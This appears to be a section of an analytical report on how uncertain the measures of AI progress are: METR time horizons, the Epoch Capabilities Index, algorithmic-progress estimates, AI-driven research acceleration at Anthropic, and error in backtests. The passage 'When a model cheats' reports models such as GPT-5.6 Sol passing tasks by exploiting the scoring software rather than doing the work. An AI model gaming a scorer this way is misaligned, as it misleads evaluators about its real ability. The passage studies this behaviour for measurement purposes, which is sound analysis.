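Until March 2026, METR's calculation also mistakenly included a penalty for steep slopes. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it made growth look a little too fast. The effect on the trend was small because 20% is about a third of a doubling. If the horizon doubled six times in two years, an error that size in the last value would make the doubling time look like 3.8 months instead of 4.0.

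The table applies METR's alternatives to Opus 4.6 and converts each change into time, assuming that horizons double every four months.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon | Difference | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | | |
| Every task under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h | −25% | 1.7 |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | −30% | 2.1 |
| Rough correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 2.6 |
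| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | 3.0 |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | −55% | 4.7 |

Each result is inside METR's interval, though the last one only barely. But all of them are below 12 hours, and METR found that most reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. An analyst who uses the 12-hour figure in a backtest is therefore more likely to overstate the horizon than to understate it.

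### When a model cheats

Some models pass a task by exploiting the scoring software instead of doing the work. METR then has to decide how to count the attempt, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this decision affected the estimate more than all the changes in the table combined. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

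None of the three rules gives a clean measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated works only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful because a model may cheat most when it can't find an honest solution. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy a scorer, which is a different skill from solving the task.

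The two higher figures are also extrapolations, since the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Even a trend based on the lowest figure can be misleading. If one generation of models cheats more than the previous one, METR's horizons will rise too slowly under the strictest rule and too quickly under the most lenient, even if the models' ability to do the tasks honestly hasn't changed.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

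Critics also question how much a 50% horizon on software tasks can tell us about AI in general. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% is a low bar because generative AI's main weakness has been reliability. He points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% or 95% success. That is true of Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon of about 70 minutes is far shorter than the longest tasks in the suite. But the 80% horizon isn't necessarily more precise. For Opus 4.6, METR's alternative curves changed it by a factor of about 2, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon.

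*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 and addressed some of these limits. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some tasks required judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and models scored the arguments less well than people did.

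*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures came through two news outlets, without an uncertainty interval. METR's new, longer tasks should help it find the point at which the strongest models start to fail. But Newsroom America describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates, and METR's analysis found estimates less accurate than timings. Adding them may therefore have reduced the error from having too few long tasks but increased the error from uncertain human times.

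AI looks much weaker on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two results reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do on real research.

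The gap in growth is less clear than the gap in level. In March, OpenAI's success rates were 23% and 13%, which imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by the same crude method. The horizon then doubled roughly every five months between March and October, not much slower than METR's trend. Naam found much slower growth than forecasters had projected, but he looked at 80% success and started in June. Two broad groups of tasks are too little data to show whether the growth rates differ, and OpenAI's mixture of tasks may have changed as its staff gave agents harder work. An analyst who used METR's horizons to forecast how long a job AI can do inside a company could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

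### How the ECI is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model borrowed from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

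The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every value would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. These two scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI chose them. The models' actual capabilities are still uncertain, and any error in estimating the gap between them affects the other models' scores.

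Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November 2026. It previously recalculated it on hundreds of resampled datasets and used the spread of results as the uncertainty interval. It now uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible capabilities, difficulties and slopes and gives more weight to the combinations that best fit the observed scores. The reported ECI is the average of the resulting distribution, with a 90% interval around it.

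Epoch AI's *Publications* summarises Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry's report on the change and says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Direct comparisons are useful because if Epoch AI has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both capability estimates will be off in the same direction. With the new method, an analyst can count how often one model scores higher across every plausible combination of values, which is more informative than checking whether the models' intervals overlap.

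ECI values from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, even when the benchmark results are the same. Many of the earlier intervals were lopsided. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave the December 2024 version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash an ECI of 135.2, with an interval of 124.3 to 136.9. If the new method produced a distribution with that shape, its average would probably be below 135.2, and the model's score would fall.

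### From index points to months

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, an interval 5 points wide covers a little over four months of progress. The intervals below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, so they use the older method.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width | Months of progress |
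|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | 17.3 | 14.8 |

GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because its score is so close to that of GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 150. The intervals of the strongest models are wider and overlap, so we can't tell from this table whether Claude Fable 5 was really ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Growth over a longer period is much more certain. The highest ECI among reasoning models rose 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026, about four times the width of the interval for Fable 5.

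The same interval can cover much more time when progress is slow. The original GPT-4 had an interval 9.3 points wide. Before reasoning models, the highest ECI rose by 6 points a year, so that interval covered about 19 months of progress.

For Opus 4.6, the ECI interval spans less than three months of progress, compared with about 15 months for METR's horizon. The ECI draws on many more tests, which should make it more precise. But its interval is also narrow because Epoch AI leaves out uncertainty about the anchors and describes capability with a single number, which doesn't allow for a model having advanced much further in coding than in other work. The interval also wouldn't reveal contamination that raised a model's scores on most of the benchmarks at once, because the calculation would count the higher scores as higher capability.

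The interval also doesn't account for whether benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI.

Predictions of the ECI need a wider range than measurements of it. Epoch AI extended the ECI trend to 1 January 2027 and predicted that a new leading model would score about 170, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.4. The range covers almost nine months of progress, and it allows for error in the trend and for individual models scoring above or below it.

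### Why near-perfect scores give less precise estimates

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. On the ECI's curve, scores barely change with capability in that region, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the capability estimate. For a score of p, the conversion is approximately:

error in capability = error in score ÷ (slope × p × (1 − p))

Epoch AI accounts for scores varying less near 0% and 100% than in the middle, but this only partly makes up for the curve being flatter there. Suppose a benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21, and scores near 50% have a standard deviation of 5 points.

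| Expected score | Standard deviation of score (points) | Standard deviation of capability (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 4.8 |

A score of 99% is five times as precise as a score of 50%, but the capability estimate based on it is only a fifth as precise. Faulty questions make this worse because they put a ceiling on scores, and the curve assigns the same capability to every model that reaches it.

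A perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's estimated capability, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Epoch AI treats a score of 100% as 99.9% so that the calculation works. It also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment. A model that exceeded 90% on almost every benchmark would have no ECI until testers ran it on harder ones.

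Time horizon estimates can also be imprecise. *Think Fast*, a separate project, measures how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to saturating the project's tasks, which left an estimate of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Even a range this wide can be enough to check some forecasts. The project had predicted a median of 7 minutes by 2028, which is below the low end of Astra's range.

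### How a new scale can change a trend

Suppose that models' true horizons double every six months, and that METR tests three models released six months apart. It records 1 hour for the first and 2 hours for the second. It then switches to a new suite that gives every model a 30% longer horizon, and records 5.2 hours for the third. The doubling time appears to have fallen from six months to 4.4. Testing all three models on the new suite gives 1.3, 2.6 and 5.2 hours, which is a steady doubling every six months.

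METR made a change of this kind in January 2026, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old and new versions separate. METR retested 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates (METR, 2026), and the new values were mostly inside the old intervals. That is reassuring about individual models but less so about the trend, because the intervals are wide enough to hide a shift that grows with capability. METR couldn't easily retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to their tools. A series that goes back to those models has to combine versions, and the 14 models with both values can be used to link them, as Costa did.

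The ECI's anchors can have a similar effect. Suppose that on Epoch AI's scale before anchoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a later model at 3.0. The later model's ECI is then 160. If new benchmark results lower GPT-5's value to 1.8, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the later model rises to 163.3. Its lead over GPT-5 grows from 10 points to 13.3, so progress since GPT-5 looks a third faster even though nobody has retested the later model.

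Converting the ECI back into benchmark scores can also make steady growth look like a surge followed by a slowdown. Four models released a year apart, with ECIs of 124, 138, 152 and 166, would score about 1%, 17%, 80% and 99% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty. Their scores would rise by 16, 63 and 19 points, although capability grew by 14 ECI points every year. A forecaster who says that progress will accelerate needs to name the scale, since the forecast can be right on one scale and wrong on another for the same models.

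The estimates also depend on which models are included. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a sustained acceleration in Anthropic's ECI is much stronger when the data include models the company hasn't released. The doubling time on METR's chart similarly depends on the starting point. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 is 10% shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart, but only about half the 207 days Kwa and colleagues found when they fitted models going back to 2019.

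## How well are algorithmic progress and AI's effect on research speed known?

Many progress models attribute growth in AI capability partly to more training compute and partly to better algorithms. They express the contribution of better algorithms as algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Some also include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better algorithms.

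Nobody can directly observe algorithmic progress or AI's effect on research speed. Analysts estimate algorithmic progress from compute figures and capability scores, so errors in either affect the estimate. AI's effect on research speed is even harder to measure, because analysts must compare a company's actual pace with the pace it would have managed without AI.

### Two models of equal capability

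Suppose that one model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and that another, released two years later, reached the same capability with 10^24. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, which is 3.2-fold a year:

annual algorithmic progress = (earlier compute ÷ later compute)^(1 ÷ years between releases)

The true fall was 3.3-fold (1.8-fold a year) if the record for the earlier model was three times too high, and 30-fold (5.5-fold a year) if it was three times too low. Epoch AI's best confidence class allows errors of this size.

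Both compute figures are usually uncertain. If both are in that best class and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the annual rate runs from 1.5 to 6.9. If both are in the next class, Likely, the interval runs from 0.6 to 16, and a rate below 1 would mean that algorithms had got worse. A longer gap between the models narrows the interval, because the same error is spread over more years. Shared errors, such as the same overestimate of utilisation for both models, cancel in the ratio.

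Two models are rarely exactly equal in capability, either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a fit in which a difference of 0.1 on its capability scale corresponds to a 1.8-fold difference in compute. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 is larger than 0.1. If the later model in the example was really 0.1 better than the earlier one, algorithmic progress was 4.3-fold a year.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

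*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, for pretraining only. Developers increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to separate the two by looking at families of models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data. Within a family, only compute should explain why one model is better than another. The paper fits this equation:

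capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The value of k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The researchers found k from the families, then calculated b for each leading model and measured how quickly it rose. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k). With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, that factor is about six.

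The researchers had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each, and the families disagree.

| Family used to find k | k | Algorithmic progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The paper therefore gives a range of 1 to 50 around its central estimate of 6. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Meta has documented its models fairly well, so better compute data would probably not settle which value of k is right.

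The central estimate also depends on which models count as leading. It rises to ninefold if the method follows the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models. Including distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output, lowers it to about fivefold. The method also assumes that algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption the researchers could not test in detail.

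A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, studied catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it. The researcher grouped models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis index and estimated a rate for each group. The median was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Rates for individual groups ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold.

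Another researcher objected that these results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, since both used a lot of compute for what they could do. When the MIRI researcher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell from 58 to 44. The critic conceded the point but still thought the method unreliable, because its results varied so much with choices that should hardly matter.

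The main analysis used only compute values that Epoch AI rated Confident or Likely, but leaving out poor data can bias the result. As the MIRI researcher acknowledged, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but it had no good compute estimate. Grok 3 therefore became the starting point. Suppose that o1 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that a model released a year after Grok 3 matched both with 5 × 10^24. Compute would have fallen tenfold from o1's level, but 92-fold from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26. Leaving out o1 would raise the estimate of progress in this example, but the critic expected missing closed models to lower it in most cases, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

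By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less than they had seemed to. The MIRI researcher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress and made a forecast for September 2026 that implied a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 4 to 63. But the critic expected this measure to exaggerate real progress, partly because developers may have tuned newer models more closely to benchmarks. The forecast used the September 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis has revised it repeatedly since, so scoring the forecast would require testing newer models on the old version.

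The 2024 estimate and the MIRI researcher's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Predicting when a smaller company could match today's best model requires the catch-up rate. Forecasting what the best models will do next requires the rate at the frontier, where the estimates are closer to threefold or sixfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, then combined with algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to a 15-fold or 30-fold annual increase in compute. A thousandfold increase would then take 2.5 or 2.0 years, so doubling the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by about six months.

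### When the compute figure comes from the benchmark

Epoch AI estimates some models' undisclosed compute from their benchmark scores, but analysts can't use these estimates to measure algorithmic progress. Each estimate is roughly the compute that other models would have needed to get the same score, so it misses any improvement in the model's own algorithms.

In the example of the two equal models, suppose the developer of the later one disclosed nothing. An analyst who fitted a curve to models from the earlier period would estimate that the later model took 10^25 FLOP to train, instead of the true 10^24. The compute needed to reach that score would then seem not to have fallen. If half the models in a dataset had estimates like this, the estimated average rate of decline in compute needed would be half the true rate on a log scale, or 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold.

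Epoch AI advises leaving such values out of studies that relate benchmarks to compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that researchers can filter them out. Filtering removes the circularity but leaves even fewer closed models in the dataset.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of training compute causes an error in the other direction. If that phase grows within a year from almost nothing to as much compute as pretraining, algorithmic progress over the year will look twice as fast as it was. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. If a model takes less compute to train but more to run, some of the compute has only moved from training to use, but a measure based on training compute alone counts the whole reduction as progress.

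### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

The most detailed outside evidence on AI's contribution to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens.

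METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind this estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on which models and methods are used.

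| Basis | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | |

The 95% interval assumes that the chosen method is right. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that changing the analysis gives estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

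METR offers two explanations for the lower result with other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Both are plausible, but only the first would favor the lower result.

Every figure in the table is a ratio of two growth rates, so an error in the earlier rate matters as much as one in the later rate. If an index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if the earlier rate should have been 12, the ratio is 1.6. The news site Infobae reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

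The later rate depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to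 check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders who use the estimate of 2 in a backtest are relying on METR's judgement.

Small differences in the estimated speed-up from AI can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was more definite than the data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that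 catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Even an exact measurement of faster progress would not show what caused it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that leading models' capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, about the same acceleration as METR found at Anthropic. The acceleration began several months before the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method may therefore be able to double the pace of progress even if AI does little of the research.

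An analysis can also find an acceleration where there is none. *Rosetta Stone* ran its detection method on simulated data with steady growth, and the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. That rate does not apply to METR's report, which used different methods and much more evidence, but it shows how easily a short, noisy series can appear to accelerate.

METR, which had access to internal compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Before METR's report, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR is much less sure what did cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a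 large part in late 2025.

The estimate of AI's added effect depends on two uncertain figures, the increase in the pace of progress and AI's share of that increase. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help, so AI's added effect would be a factor of 1.7 (2.0 divided by 1.2). If AI caused only half the increase, the factor would be 1.3. With AI's share fixed at 80%, an overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the old one gives factors between 1.2 and 2.1. All these factors exclude any help researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025.

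A progress model that predicts how much AI speeds up research should therefore be checked against a figure like 1.7, with a wide interval, rather than against the doubling itself. This figure is for how fast capability grows, not how much work researchers get done. If AI doubled that work but experiments still had to wait for chips, capability would grow less than twice as fast.

### What staff say about their own productivity

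Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's.

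The second reason can account for a large gap even if everyone answered accurately. Suppose that AI makes someone 12 times as fast at half of their work and has no effect on the other half. They then need 54% of the original time, so they are only 1.8 times as fast overall. Employees who think mainly of the tasks they give to AI could honestly report being 12 times as fast.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

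In May, METR (2026) published a survey of AI users that produced more modest estimates. The median respondent reported a 1.4-fold to 2-fold change in the value of their work and a threefold change in speed. METR expects speed to overstate value, so a progress model would have quite different targets depending on which measure was used to check it. Looking back, respondents put the change in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, but METR still saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported changes.

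### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR's doubts go back to a randomised trial it ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but they took about 20% longer with it, according to ej88's summary in *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*. Respondents to the later survey remembered a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, which falls within the trial period. The two groups and the two measures differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the trial is a reason to treat the remembered gain with caution.

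The result is now dated, since it concerned the AI tools of early 2025. METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that newer models do seem to speed developers up. But the finding that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work still holds.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reports that as AI became more useful, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and some of its records of time spent were unreliable.

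Developers could also keep particular tasks out of the trial, and METR (2026) warns that the true speed-up could be much higher for the missing people and tasks. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for only five of them. All ten then take 7.5 hours with AI, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds those five tasks because they might have to do them without AI, the trial covers only the other five and shows no saving.

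This bias probably grows as AI improves, since better tools make people less willing to work without them. A series of such trials could then show little change in AI's effect while the true effect was rising quickly. METR decided to redesign the study and look for other ways to measure productivity. Self-reports will probably remain in use because they are cheap to collect and don't require anyone to give up AI. The 2025 trial is the main check on their accuracy, but its method has become harder to repeat.

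## What does error in the observed values do to a backtest?

A backtest measures the gap between a model's predictions and the observed values, so any error in the observed values becomes part of that gap. Engineers have the same problem when they check a computer simulation against an experiment, because their instruments are imperfect too. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard method for handling this error, and the method needs few changes to work for AI progress models.

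### The engineers' rule

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, builds on an approach that Coleman and Stern, in *Uncertainties and CFD Code Validation*, proposed in 1997. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), a meeting in Lisbon on the simulation of fluids, used a simplified version of the standard. The procedure starts with the comparison error, E:

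E = simulation − data

It then combines every uncertainty except the model's own error into a validation uncertainty, U:

U = √(numerical uncertainty² + input uncertainty² + data uncertainty²)

Numerical uncertainty comes from solving the model's equations approximately, and input uncertainty comes from not knowing the exact input values. Adding the uncertainties in quadrature (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) is correct when the errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel. If each uncertainty is a 95% range, the model's own error lies between E − U and E + U with about 95% confidence.

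Suppose a progress model predicts that a training run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the database lists 2 × 10^25. The difference between them, E, is 0.30 on the log10 scale. If the record belongs to Epoch AI's Likely class, its 90% interval extends 1.0 either way on that scale. With no other uncertainty, the model's error is between −0.70 and 1.30, so the prediction could be anywhere from 5 times too low to 20 times too high. Adding an input uncertainty of 0.5 would raise U only from 1.0 to 1.12, because U is the square root of a sum of squares and the largest term accounts for most of that sum.

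### Why agreement may mean little

When E is smaller than U, the workshop's procedure treats the model's error as lost in the "noise level" of the other uncertainties. The data then can't reveal the model's error, so the result doesn't show that the error is small. A rival prediction of 10^26 FLOP for the same run would also fall within the record's interval, although it is 2.5 times the first prediction. Poor data also make agreement easier to reach, so a model that fails against a Confident record could pass against a Speculative one without having improved.

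A teaching example in ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) shows how a model can agree with the data and still be inadequate. A simulation predicts that a ball will travel 86.61 metres on average, and ten real launches average 80.26 metres, so the gap, E, is 6.35 metres. The standard deviations are 2.78 metres for numerical error, 5.89 for the inputs and 2.01 for the measurements. The gap is less than their combined standard deviation of 6.8 metres, but the user in the example needs predictions accurate to within 7 metres. ASME adds the gap to the combined uncertainty, gets about 13 metres, and concludes that the model isn't good enough yet.

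Another paper from the Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis recommends that analysts report how closely the model and data agree, then decide separately whether that is close enough for a particular use. A twofold discrepancy in training compute might not matter to someone forecasting the 2050s, but it would matter to a regulator who needs to know how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

The sum of squares also fails when the prediction and the data share an error. Suppose Epoch AI assumed 50% utilisation for every model when the true figure was 30%, and a forecaster fitted a trend to those records. The forecast and the later records would then both overstate compute by a factor of 1.67. This shared error cancels in E, so the backtest could show almost perfect agreement, but the formula would count the error twice, once as input uncertainty and once as data uncertainty.

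### Random error in the outcome

Most backtests compare several models, so an analyst also needs to know whether errors in the data can change their order. Let a be a model's true error (its prediction minus the true value) and u the error in the record. The backtest observes a − u, and its square is:

(a − u)² = a² − 2au + u²

If u averages zero and is unrelated to a, the middle term also averages zero, and the expected squared error is the true squared error plus the variance of u. That variance is the same for every model checked against the same records, so it doesn't change their expected ranking.

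Error in the observed values does make the models look more alike, however. Two models with true RMSEs of 0.2 and 0.3 orders of magnitude would have expected RMSEs of about 0.64 and 0.68 when tested against records in the Likely class, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.61. The worse model's true RMSE is 50% larger than the better one's, but its expected RMSE in the backtest is only 6% larger.

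Chance can easily reverse a difference that small. The table compares a model that always predicts the true compute with one that always predicts twice as much. The middle column gives the probability that the wrong model does better on a single record. The last column gives the number of independent records needed for the expected difference in squared error to be twice its standard error.

| Class of record | Wrong model does better on one record | Records needed |
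|---|---|---|
| Confident | 30% | 15 |
| Likely | 40% | 65 |
| Speculative | 43% | 145 |

A score also depends on the quality of the data, which makes scores from different periods hard to compare. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, warns that changes in observation quality can hide real changes in a forecaster's performance. Suppose a forecaster's true RMSE improves from 0.4 to 0.3 while disclosure gets worse and the records go from Confident to Likely. The measured RMSE rises from 0.49 to 0.68, so the forecaster seems to have got worse.

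### Error in a predictor

Random error does different damage when it affects the variable a model predicts from. A model that predicts benchmark scores from training compute needs a slope, the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. The usual least-squares slope is the covariance of compute and score divided by the variance of compute. Random errors in compute leave the expected covariance unchanged because they have nothing to do with the scores, but they add to the variance. The fitted slope is therefore too shallow:

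fitted slope ≈ true slope × var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(u))

Here x is the true log compute and u is its error. Statisticians call the effect attenuation. Its size depends on how much true compute varies across the models, as the table shows.

| Class of record | Share of the slope left, if true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 | Share left, if 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 75% | 92% |
| Likely | 40% | 73% |
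| Speculative | 23% | 55% |

Attenuation is worst for the models that forecasters care about most, because frontier models from the same year may differ little in compute. With Likely records and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 compute, a true gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute would appear as a gain of 4 points. Adding more models would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the slope.

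Attenuation can also inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates sixfold progress a year, using the slope of capability against log compute. If errors in compute had shrunk that slope by just 10%, and frontier compute grew fivefold a year, the true figure would be about fourfold. The slope came from Meta's well-documented model families, so the real shrinkage is probably smaller.

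This problem mostly doesn't affect trends over time, because analysts usually know release dates to the day. Compute is then the outcome, so errors in it make the fitted growth rate less precise but don't pull it towards zero.

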